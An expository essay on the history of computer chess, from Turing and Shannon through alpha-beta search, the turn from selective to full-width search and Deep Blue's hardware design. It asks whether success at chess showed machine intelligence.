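# Deep Blue and the gap between winning at a task and solving intelligence

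## How chess came to stand for intelligence

On 11 May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves.

The researchers who proposed a chess machine half a century before Deep Blue wanted to know whether a machine could think and, if so, how to build one and what it would reveal about human thought. Chess was their test case because they supposed that a program would have to think to play well, and anyone could see whether it played well. Deep Blue met this test mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which left open the problem of building a generally intelligent machine. The same gap between doing well at a task and having general intelligence has since appeared with machines in Go, quiz shows, language tests and mathematics.

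People linked chess with the mind long before computers existed. Ensmenger's (2011) history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, begins with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton that the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. Its owners exhibited it for 84 years, and a human player hidden inside beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. In 1914, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo showed the first genuine chess automaton, which could win one simple ending, king and rook against king.

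### Why researchers chose chess

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, chose chess partly by ruling out other options. *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) traces his reasoning through an unpublished report he wrote in 1948. Turing first considered replacing a whole man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain, but judged this method too slow. He thought it more practical to build a brain with almost no body, and listed games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as things it could work on. He favoured games and cryptography because they require little contact with the outside world.

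The same report describes an experiment with a "paper machine", Turing's term for a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper. He thought it easy to write rules that would let it play a passable game. A weak player in one room exchanges moves with an opponent in another, and has to tell whether the opponent is a second weak player or a paper machine. Turing reported having tried a version of this, and Łupkowski regards it as a prototype of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. The sample questions for that test in Turing (1950) ask for a sonnet, an addition and a chess move in an ending with king and rook against king. Torres y Quevedo's device had played that ending in 1914, so the chess question could show little by itself, and the test relied on the interrogator's freedom to change the subject.

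Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave chess a more central place. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance but hoped that work on it would help solve others, including translation, logical deduction and the routing of telephone calls. Chess suited this purpose because its rules define the legal moves and the goal exactly, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. In a popular version of the argument, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Shannon added that games against people would clearly measure the machine's ability.

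Shannon's remaining reason was that people generally believe skilled chess requires thinking. If a machine played well, they would have to accept that a machine can think or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'" so that chess no longer counted. Because the premise was a common opinion, a successful machine could show that opinion to be mistaken as easily as it could show that machines think. Shannon allowed for both outcomes before anyone had a working chess program.

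Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built one of the early chess programs in the 1950s, set a stricter condition in their 1958 paper on chess programs. According to Ensmenger, they required a machine to make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued the work as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". Simon, a political scientist by training who later won the Nobel prize in economics, thought that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

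Simon also expected success soon. On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, he delivered an address written with Newell and published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. It also predicted that by then a computer would have proved an important new mathematical theorem and written music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. These predictions were based on a handful of programs, of which one found proofs of theorems, one played a fair game of checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. The economics blog Conversable Economist, in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020),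 reprints the predictions and notes that the one about chess took until 1997, and vastly more powerful computers, to come true.

*Computer Chess*, a Dr. Dobb's article from the early 1990s, reports that Simon was embarrassed but stood by the forecast when the article's author asked him about it in the 1960s. Simon explained that the ten years had assumed many more researchers would take up the problem, so the prediction still held if one counted ten years' worth of effort. This defence replaced a date that anyone could check with an amount of work that nobody had measured.

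The best-known comparison for computer chess is with drosophila, the fruit fly on which geneticists had done much of their basic work. In 1965 the mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on correspondence chess at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, and he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. The physicists were not persuaded, and according to Ensmenger, Kronrod eventually lost the directorship because of their complaints. Simon and the psychologist William Chase put the comparison into print in 1973.

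John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, compared chess to the fruit flies used in genetics. In *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) observed that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but geneticists experiment on flies because a bottle holds a thousand of them and a new generation takes two weeks. They do this to study genetics rather than to breed better flies, and by the same reasoning a chess program was valuable for what it taught about intelligence. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had rarely pursued scientific aims and had turned the subject into a sport and a business.

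Ensmenger doubts that the structure of chess explains its success as a research subject. Checkers, Nim and Go also have exact rules and clear winners, and early researchers tried all of them. Chess had institutions that the others lacked, at least in the West. Players had long recorded games in a standard notation, so programmers inherited a large literature of openings, endings and annotated games that they could give to a machine or use to test it. Tournaments supplied opponents, referees and publicity, and correspondence players were already used to opponents they could not see. Chess also had prestige as the game of scholars and kings. Employers in the computer industry shared this admiration, and in the 1950s and 1960s they advertised for chess players when they wanted programmers. Most of these advantages made chess easier to work on or made progress look more impressive to outsiders,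 which does not establish how much of intelligence the game involves.

### A scale for progress

Ratings were the advantage that mattered most to a field in need of visible results. The US Chess Federation adopted the system of the physicist Arpad Elo in the 1960s. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, from which one can compute the expected score between two players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

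E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. For a player rated 2,800 who meets one rated 2,600, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and E = 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. The stronger player should take about 7.6 points from ten games.

With such a scale, people could extrapolate ratings to forecast when machines would overtake humans. The Dr. Dobb's article put the gain of the best programs at about 40 points a year and that of the best humans at about 2, and projected that the programs would catch up in 1997, at a rating near 2,820. Its author had more faith in IBM's new parallel hardware and thought 1994 was possible. The article expected a machine champion to mean little for the rest of artificial intelligence, where speech, robotics and common-sense reasoning had no comparable scale. Elo's formula uses only the results of games,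 so it doesn't measure how a player finds the moves, which is what Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted to know.

### From playing well to thinking

The early researchers seldom wrote out the argument that connected a chess champion with a thinking machine. Put together from their remarks, it runs as follows:

1. People need general powers of thought, such as planning, judgment and imagination, to play chess well.
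2. What people need in order to play well, a machine will need too. (This is the hidden premise.)
3. A machine that plays chess well therefore has general powers of thought.
4. Such powers serve for other problems too, so whoever builds a champion chess machine has largely found out how to build a general intelligence.

Even the claim about people is open to some doubt. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how well players could rebuild a position after seeing it for a few seconds. Max Euwe, a former world champion, could rebuild a board of perhaps 25 pieces without error, and weaker players made more mistakes. But when the pieces stood on random squares, everyone did badly. So at least part of a master's strength is a memory for the kinds of position that occur in chess, which may be of little use elsewhere.

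The argument depends more on its hidden premise, and Shannon's own paper contains a small counterexample to that premise. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from several piles. Suppose the number of matches in each pile is written in binary, one above the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. A person who doesn't know this rule has to think hard to play well, but a machine can play perfectly by counting ones, and Westinghouse exhibited such a machine at the New York World's Fair.

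Chess has no known formula of this kind, and there was a serious argument for the premise. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 combinations of a move and a reply. A game of 40 moves by each side would then have 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible continuations. A machine checking a million of these per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Since no computer could check them all, it seemed that a strong one would have to judge which lines to examine, as a master does. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter still expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent.

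The argument's weakness is that a machine can beat people without playing perfectly. It needs only to make fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent, and it may do so with methods no person could use. Shannon came close to saying this. He saw no need to design a strategy "in our own image", and advised that because a computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognition, it should make "more use of brutal calculation than humans". Finding out how far calculation alone could go required experiments, and in 1950 nobody had the hardware to run them.

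A proxy task is a well-defined task, such as winning at chess, that researchers use as a stand-in for an underlying capacity that is hard to define or measure, in this case general reasoning. A narrow system performs well on one kind of task but cannot apply that skill to others. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is meant to measure. A test can have construct validity for one population but not another. Even if chess did pick out the better reasoners among humans, who all have much the same kind of brain and cannot examine millions of positions, it might not do so among machines.

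### Three meanings of "solved"

After 1997 it became natural to say that computers had solved chess. "Solved" has at least three meanings, and a computer can achieve one without achieving the others.

Mathematicians call a game solved when they know its outcome under perfect play. Shannon pointed out that chess must have such an outcome because it involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and the rules bring every game to an end. From the starting position, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if neither side errs, but Deep Blue's victory did not establish the outcome for chess. Knowing the outcome also doesn't necessarily make anyone a better player. Shannon imagined a version of chess in which a player may pass. White can then be sure of at least a draw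 by playing a winning first move if there is one and passing if there isn't, since passing leaves Black facing the same position in mirror image, again with no winning move. This proof doesn't help a player choose moves during a game.

People ordinarily call a game solved when a machine beats the best human player, as happened in chess. This standard depends on how well people play, so a program can meet it while making errors that a perfect player would punish.

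Simon's remark about the core of human intellectual endeavor was about reproducing the intellectual capacity that people use to play chess. A machine with that capacity could learn a new game from a description of the rules, or apply what it knew about planning to a problem that was not a game. It might still play chess badly, since most people have this capacity and nearly all of them would lose to Kasparov.

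## How chess programs gave up imitating human players

Shannon advised that chess programs calculate more than a human player does, but he did not say how much more. Programmers settled this by trial over the next four decades. Most began by having the machine pick out a few promising moves, as people do, but the programs that came to dominate tournaments examined every move.

### Minimax search and alpha-beta pruning

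A chess program has to compare positions that it cannot follow to the end of the game. It uses an evaluation function, a formula that gives a position a numerical score without searching further. Shannon offered this one as an illustration:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's of kings (k), queens (q), rooks (r), bishops (b), knights (n), pawns (p), legal moves (m) and weak pawns (w), meaning doubled, backward or isolated ones. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and five more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 + 0.5 = 2.5 in White's favour. Such a formula works only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, it puts White nine points ahead even though Black is about to recapture.

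Minimax search chooses a move by assuming that each side picks the continuation best for itself. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions that score 3 and 5 for White. Black would choose the 3, so A scores 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so Black can hold White to 2 or less after B, whatever the other reply scores. Since White can get 3 from A, the program can reject B without looking at the other reply.

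This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. As it searches, the program keeps two numbers: alpha, the lowest score White is already sure of getting, and beta, the highest score Black has to allow. It abandons a line as soon as the two meet or cross. The skipped positions could not have changed the result, so the program's move is as good as the one a full minimax search would choose. Newell, Shaw and Simon described this kind of pruning in 1958, and McCarthy's group at MIT may have had the idea earlier.

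The saving is very large. A position has about 35 legal moves on average, and a ply is one move by one player, so a search of 6 ply (three moves by each side) reaches 35^6 = 1,838,265,625 end positions. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the smallest number that alpha-beta has to score, for W moves per position and a depth of D ply:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For 6 ply this comes to 2 × 35³ − 1 = 85,749, about one position in 21,000.

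To reach this minimum, the program would have to try the best move first in every position, but it can't identify the best move without searching. In the small tree above, a program that started with B would have had to score all four positions. Programmers therefore put much work into guessing a good order. Their programs tried captures first, then moves that had refuted other lines, and kept a table of positions they had already searched. They also searched to 1 ply, then 2, then 3, and used each result to order the next search. Early experimenters were surprised to find that this repetition often took less time than searching straight to the full depth.

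Searching to a fixed depth also produces a characteristic blunder called the horizon effect. Marsland shows a position in which Black must lose the queen. Black can delay the loss beyond the eighth ply by offering four pawns one after another, so a program searching 8 ply no longer detects it. The program then gives away the pawns and loses the queen as well. Programmers reduced the problem by searching captures and other forcing moves more deeply than other moves, but in 1991 every program still had it.

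### Examining every move or only the promising ones

Shannon distinguished two strategies. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. A type B program examines only moves that look worth exploring and follows each line until the position is quiet. He expected type A to be slow and weak. With about 30 moves per position, three moves by each side lead to roughly a billion positions. Even at a million positions a second, which he called very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes per move.

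Shannon's alternative, the type B program, was modeled on human players. He cited an experiment in which de Groot asked a chess master to think aloud, and the master considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all. A type B program would imitate this selectivity with a second formula that rated moves, giving high marks to checks, captures and attacks. Shannon warned that the program must not discard moves that merely look bad, because offering a piece is often very strong.

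Shannon's estimate for type A programs did not account for alpha-beta pruning. With pruning, 30 legal moves per position and the best possible move order, a 6-ply search examines about 54,000 positions, which would take about a twentieth of a second at the speed Shannon assumed. No real program ordered moves that well, but pruning could still avoid much of the computation that had made it seem necessary to search only selected moves.

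The first programs did not settle the question. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* record that Turing's hand-simulated program followed only lines with captures, played aimlessly and lost to a weak player. A type A program at Los Alamos beat weak players, but it played on a 6-by-6 board and took 12 minutes to search 4 ply. Alex Bernstein's 1957 type B program for the IBM 704 played full chess like a passable amateur, searching 4 ply in 8 minutes.

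Mac Hack Six, which Richard Greenblatt and others wrote at MIT in the 1960s, was the best of the early selective programs. It considered a limited number of moves in each position, usually fewer as it searched deeper, and stored positions to avoid searching them twice. According to Ensmenger, in 1967 it became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play. Marsland judges it better than most casual players.

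### The change at Northwestern

Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, engineering students at Northwestern University, began a chess program in 1968, and David Slate, a physics student, joined them the next year. Their program was selective too. It won the first three American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. But in a chapter quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin rated the last selective version, Chess 3.6, at "low class C", a little above 1,400 in the American rating system. They expected its weakness to show in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders". The code was also so disorderly that they had trouble finding the evaluation function in the listing.

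In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin rewrote their chess program. Dissatisfied with the routine that picked plausible moves, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The new program, Chess 4.0, won that year's computer chess championship after only a few months' work and little tuning. In January 1974 it entered a tournament with 50 people, scored 4.5 out of 6 and tied for third place. *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020) gives its performance rating there as 1,736. Six games give only a rough measurement, but the advantage of full-width searching was clear enough that most other programmers adopted it.

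The selective programs had failed on the point Shannon warned about. They could discard a move safely only if they could recognise it as bad from the position alone, before any search. Marsland reports that such programs kept missing sacrifices, and that formulas elaborate enough to recognise them took too long to compute. A full-width program finds a sacrifice without having to recognise it as one, provided that the gain comes within its search depth.

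David Wilkins's program Paradise had some success with selective search. It made plans from a detailed analysis of the position and searched a small fraction of the usual tree. It did better than Chess 4.4 on a standard set of sharp tactical positions, but took nine times as long. That was too slow for tournament play, and none of the leading programs of the 1980s adopted its methods.

A match against the Northwestern program also settled a bet. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He later recalled that no program had been worth playing until 1977, and that the rise of Chess 4.5 made it time to "defend the human race against the coming invasion". He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, though *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, notes that the program took a game from him. Simon had predicted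 a computer world champion by 1967, but in 1978 the best program still could not win a match against an international master.

### Belle, Cray Blitz and Deep Thought

After 1978 the main advances came from speed. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine that could only play chess, from several hundred chips worth about $20,000. According to *a short history of computer chess*, Belle examined about 180,000 positions a second, compared with 5,000 for supercomputers, and searched at least 8 ply.

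At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied for first with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence so far that "a deeper search more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge". The two machines differed in more than search, so one playoff cannot show that search decided the result, but the later champions were faster still. Cray Blitz began as a selective program. Its programmers found that the time saved by selective search was often not worth the risk, and once they had a Cray supercomputer, they switched to full-width search and won the 1983 championship.

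Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon University, put Belle's principle onto custom chips. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, and in 1989 it won the world computer championship despite several programming errors. That August it also won $10,000 from a fund set up by the inventor Edward Fredkin, for being the first program to reach a rating of 2,500. The fund's $100,000 prize for beating the world champion was still unclaimed.

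### What an extra ply was worth

Ken Thompson measured the value of search depth by having Belle play against itself, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results. In 100 games at depths from 3 to 8 ply, each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average. A second experiment of 300 games found an average gain of 217 points. Other teams ran similar tests up to 9 ply and found average gains between 195 and 232 points, with no firm sign that the gains shrank as depth increased.

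Heinz objected that these matches, mostly of 16 or 20 games, were too short to show such a thing. If a program scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of that fraction is √(w(1 − w)/n). A score of 15 out of 20 gives w = 0.75 and a standard error of 0.097, so the 95% range runs from 0.56 to 0.94. In Elo's formula that is a lead of anything from about 40 to 480 points. Heinz therefore had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play 14,650 games against itself at unequal depths:

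| Depths compared (ply) | Score of the deeper copy | Draws | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71.5% | 30.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 72.5% | 35.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 68.8% | 40.4% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 66.4% | 45.3% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 65.6% | 48.5% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 64.1% | 51.3% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 61.9% | 52.4% | 84 |

Beyond 7 ply, each additional ply of search improved results less. The deeper-searching copy still lost about one game in nine, but it won fewer games and drew more. The experiment tested one program against itself, so the exact figures may not apply to other programs or to human opponents.

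Even with alpha-beta pruning, searching one ply deeper also required about five times the speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. At a factor of five per ply, this is about 170 points a ply, close to the top of Heinz's range. By these figures, each equal gain in rating required multiplying computing power by the same factor, so ratings rose much more slowly than Ensmenger suggests in writing that the performance of minimax "scaled linearly" with hardware.

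In the same data, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. That probably overstates the effect of hardware alone, because programs also improved over the same sixty years and a correlation cannot fully separate the two. Neil Thompson and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Programmers of the time reached that level with a supercomputer because they did not yet know how to do it with less computing power.

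### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

McCarthy had complained in 1989 that chess programmers were neglecting science for sport. A month after Deep Blue's victory, he returned to the subject in *AI as Sport*, a review for the journal *Science* (McCarthy, 1997). He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their efforts from 1910 onwards on breeding racing fruit flies. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". The machine used many millions of times as much computation as a human player needs, and McCarthy took this as a measure of how little anyone understood about intelligence.

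McCarthy named three things human players do that he thought programs would need for problems harder than chess. The first is selecting which moves to consider. He conceded that chess programs had improved when they stopped doing this, since early ones sometimes threw out good moves, but said they could stop only because a chess position has about 40 moves. Go has up to 361, so even a computer must select. McCarthy dated the change in chess programs to about 1969, although Slate and Atkin's own account puts it in 1973. He added in a footnote that Deep Blue reportedly did some selecting deep in its search.

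The second is to reason by analogy. A person who has seen that a move fails doesn't analyze it again in a similar position unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program did this, and McCarthy regretted that its successors spent most of their time "rejecting the same moves millions of times apiece". Marsland describes a test of such a method in Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first world computer championship in 1974. The method cut the search to a quarter of its former size, but "the time for studying one position" rose by half. Marsland takes this to mean that the whole analysis became slower. If the phrase instead refers to each position within the search, the total time fell by more than half, and the programmers gave up a promising idea too soon.

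The third is to divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse them somewhat separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs had never done this. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on an 8-by-32 board. He thought people would play almost as well as on the normal board, while programs would be unable to search deeply. If the wide board offered 140 moves instead of 35, the best case for a 6-ply search would rise from about 86,000 positions to 5.5 million, which supports his claim about programs. He reported no test of his claim about people.

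His remedy was to hold tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a single model of personal computer, so that programmers could win only through better ideas. He was convinced that champion-level play needed far less computation than Deep Blue used, and the estimate for a 1994 personal computer suggests he was right.

McCarthy also pointed to chess research that had taught something. Barbara Liskov had shown that chess books teach players to win certain endings by judging whether one position improves on another, rather than by following a procedure. Sponsors placed little value on such work. In the 1970s McCarthy explained to an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, how a student's program for finding mating combinations was relevant to recognizing complex patterns. The official accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the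 agency's support.

### Was anything learned?

The historian Ensmenger largely agrees with McCarthy and explains how minimax came to dominate. It was easy to program and modify, and it improved with every new computer, so its users could show progress each year when other parts of artificial intelligence could not. Tournaments rewarded only that progress. Ensmenger judges that the work incrementally improved one algorithm but produced little fundamental theory about computation or human thought. He quotes two chess programmers, Mikhail Donskoy and Jonathan Schaeffer, who called the dominance of minimax the field's "fall from grace".

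This verdict is fair if the theory in question is one of human thought. It is less fair to computer science, where researchers used chess to test search methods and the formula for the size of the smallest alpha-beta tree is a theorem. Marsland, himself a chess programmer, argued in 1991 that researchers had learned an unwelcome lesson from chess. Almost every method that respected experts proposed had failed and simple computation had worked, which pushed researchers to use search in planning and problem-solving generally. Tournaments were not the only reason that programmers abandoned selective search, since Slate and Atkin were reigning champions with a selective program when they gave up that approach.

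In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) extended Marsland's point to the whole field. He argued that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they can improve their programs only by building in human knowledge. This helps at first, but it makes the programs harder to extend. As computation gets cheaper, a general method that can use more of it eventually overtakes them. In chess that method was search, and in speech recognition and computer vision, by his account, it was statistics and learning from data. Sutton described the chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge as poor losers who protested in 1997 that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people play.

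Sutton and McCarthy disagree about where general intelligence will come from. McCarthy wanted researchers to find out how people select, compare and divide problems, and to give machines those abilities. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, and would build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. Chess before 1997 is weaker evidence for this view than he suggests. More computation did beat the attempts to imitate how people select moves, but Belle's hardware was useful only for chess, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in the program that beat Kasparov.

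The champion programs stopped using human knowledge to choose which moves to examine, but they still used it to score positions. Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, calls Deep Blue a hybrid because its designers combined massive search with a great deal of expert advice about chess. He adds that researchers can't use a rule about what works "ultimately" to decide what to do in the next five or ten years. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that a program that taught itself chess on the computers of 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

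## How Deep Blue chose its moves

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, the main designers of Deep Blue, built it from 480 special-purpose chess chips and an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors. They attribute its success to the chips, parallel processing at several levels, a strong emphasis on searching some lines deeper than others, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). The chips and parallel processing made the machine fast, but the other features depended on knowledge of chess.

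Deep Blue's 18th move as White in the second game of the 1997 match, queen to d2, shows how these parts worked together.

### Books and databases

Before it searched, Deep Blue looked for the position in its opening book, a table of positions with recommended moves. If the position was there, it played the recommended move at once. The book held only a few thousand positions, because compiling one takes a lot of time and some skill at chess. The first nine moves of the game came from this book.

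Deep Blue then used its "extended book", which the designers' software had compiled from 700,000 grandmaster games. The software gave a bonus or penalty to each move played in the first 30 or so moves, covering several million positions. A move scored higher if grandmasters had played it often and recently, if strong players had chosen it, if it had led to good results, and if commentators had marked it as strong. The bonus could be as much as half a pawn. When it was unusually large, Deep Blue played the move without searching, as it did from move 10 to move 17.

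At move 18 the extended book gave the queen move a bonus of only 17 hundredths of a pawn, enough to tip a close decision, but the machine still searched and could have chosen another move. Kasparov's next move was not in the database, so from then on Deep Blue had no grandmaster games to guide it. In one game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left the machine without its opening book, but the extended book still kept it in established theory up to move 13.

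Deep Blue had endgame databases with the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces, and of some with six. When the processors reached one of these positions during a search, they could look up the result instead of estimating it. Deep Blue could still misjudge positions with more pieces. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell gives the example of rook and two pawns against rook and one pawn, all on the same side of the board. Grandmasters know this is a draw, but Deep Blue would have scored its position as better and played on for hours. The team therefore arranged for a person to decide about draws.

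### Three levels of search

According to Hsu (1999), Deep Blue divided a 12-ply search into three stages. One processor, the master, searched the first four ply, which led to about a thousand positions. All 30 processors, including the master, then searched four more ply, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. The chess chips, 16 to each processor, searched the last four ply and scored the positions they reached. With 35 legal moves per position, an unpruned four-ply search would lead to 1.5 million positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduced this to about a thousand.

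Pruning also makes the work hard to divide among processors. Alpha-beta can reject a move quickly only if it already has another move's score to compare it with. If hundreds of processors start on different moves at once, they waste time on lines that a single processor would have skipped. Campbell had worked on this problem for his master's thesis. The solution was to make a rough estimate of the position's value before dividing the work, and to share that estimate among the processors.

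Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the theoretical limit for 480 chips was about a billion. The actual speed was much lower, averaging 126 million positions a second in long searches and peaking at 330 million, according to Campbell and his co-designers. Hsu gives a higher sustained speed of 200 million, which is the better-known figure. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) lists 32 processors and 512 chips, apparently based on what IBM had released before the match, but the designers give 30 and 480.

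In three minutes, the usual time for a move, the average speed gives

126,000,000 × 180 ≈ 23 billion positions.

Without pruning, a 7-ply search requires examining 35^7, or about 64 billion, positions. Deep Blue could not have done this in three minutes, even at 200 million positions a second. With pruning, it reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 ply in that time. An unpruned 12-ply search would have taken the same hardware about 850 years.

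Marsland's formula for the smallest possible alpha-beta tree gives 3.7 billion positions at 12 ply. Deep Blue examined about six times as many, partly because it followed some lines much further than 12 ply and partly because no program orders its moves perfectly.

Pruning thus added more than five ply. Extra speed added depth much more slowly. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane estimated in *Deep Blue System Overview* (1995) that each additional ply required about six times the speed, so a machine a hundred times faster would have gained less than three ply. Campbell recalled that most of the benefit came in the first few seconds of a search, and that the last two minutes might add only one ply. The team considered having Deep Blue play every move within five or ten seconds, so that Kasparov could never leave the board to rest. They thought the pressure on him would more than make up for the lost depth,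 but were "too scared to do it".

### Inside a chess chip

The chips did nearly all of the searching. Each was what Hsu calls a "full-fledged chess machine", with its own circuits for generating moves, scoring positions and controlling a search. It had 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as the leading microprocessor of the time, and ran at 24 MHz, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*. But it needed only about ten clock cycles per position, while a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work.

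The move generator was a grid of 64 cells, one for each square of the board, wired together to match how the pieces move. To find a capture, the circuit sent signals from every piece of the side to move along the lines on which that piece could capture. It then selected the most valuable enemy piece that received a signal. That piece's cell sent signals back along the same kinds of lines, and the circuit selected the least valuable piece that could make the capture. The chip would therefore try a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn. This gave alpha-beta the good move order it needs, and ordering the moves took no extra time because all 64 cells worked at once.

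After the four ply, the chip kept examining captures and some checks until the position was quiet enough to score. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with this extra search played as well as one without it that searched four ply deeper.

The chip then scored the position in up to two steps. The fast evaluation took one clock cycle and added up the largest terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. It also detected some special conditions, such as a pawn the enemy king could no longer catch. The slow evaluation took 11 cycles. It scanned the board one column at a time and scored finer points, including pins, trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety.

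The chip could usually skip the slow evaluation. A full-width search includes every bad move by both sides, so in a 12-ply search, one side is ahead by more than a pawn in 60% to 90% of the final positions. If a side has lost its queen for nothing, its pawn structure is unlikely to make up for the loss. The chip checked for exceptions, such as endings with so few pieces that an extra one may not be enough to win. At the depths Deep Blue reached, only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation.

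King safety shows how detailed the evaluation was. A king that has not yet castled may stay in the center or castle to either side. The chip scored its safety in all three places, based on the enemy pieces that could attack it there and the pawns that sheltered it. It then combined the scores, with weights that depended on how easy castling was and which place was safest. Deep Blue's chips could recognize roughly 8,000 features, compared with the seven terms in Shannon's illustrative formula.

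In an ordinary program, each new feature slowed the search a little, so programmers had to choose between evaluating more features and searching further ahead. Deep Blue's designers largely avoided this choice because the circuits detected features in parallel, so a new one took up space on the chip but no extra time. However, they had to decide on the features before the chip was manufactured. Afterwards they could change how much a feature counted, but could only approximate one they had left out.

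### Was it brute force?

IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history site, attributes the machine's skill to "brute force computing power". The description fits the basic search, which followed the full-width approach that Slate and Atkin adopted in 1973. But the designers deliberately made the search highly uneven. The basic search reached about 12 ply, while lines the software classed as forcing went to about 40. One of their methods was the singular extension, which searches further when one move looks clearly better than all the alternatives.

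Campbell and his co-designers gave up about two ply of uniform depth in return for this unevenness. That was a considerable loss, since going from 10 to 12 ply added about 185 Elo points in Heinz's experiment with the program Fritz. The designers had concluded from an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, that the deeper a program searches, the more selective it should be. Following a forced sequence to its end also made the machine less likely to choose a bad move because of a misleading score partway through.

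Deep Blue's extensions added depth to some lines on top of the basic search, so a badly chosen extension mostly wasted time. Unlike the selective programs of the 1960s, Deep Blue did not depend on this selectivity to find a sacrifice. The rules for extending were too complicated to put on the chips in the time available, so they ran in software on the 30 processors. Because the software handled less than 1% of the positions, though about two-thirds of the depth, it could use elaborate rules without slowing the machine.

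Test games in early 1997 give some idea of how much the chip's design contributed apart from speed. A hardware fault had slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a personal computer. The slowed chip won all ten games it played against two leading commercial programs. Hsu took this as good evidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. Since speed was about equal, the difference must have come mainly from what the chip did with each position. Hsu warned that the result was weak evidence of strength against people, because the chip kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in the commercial programs.

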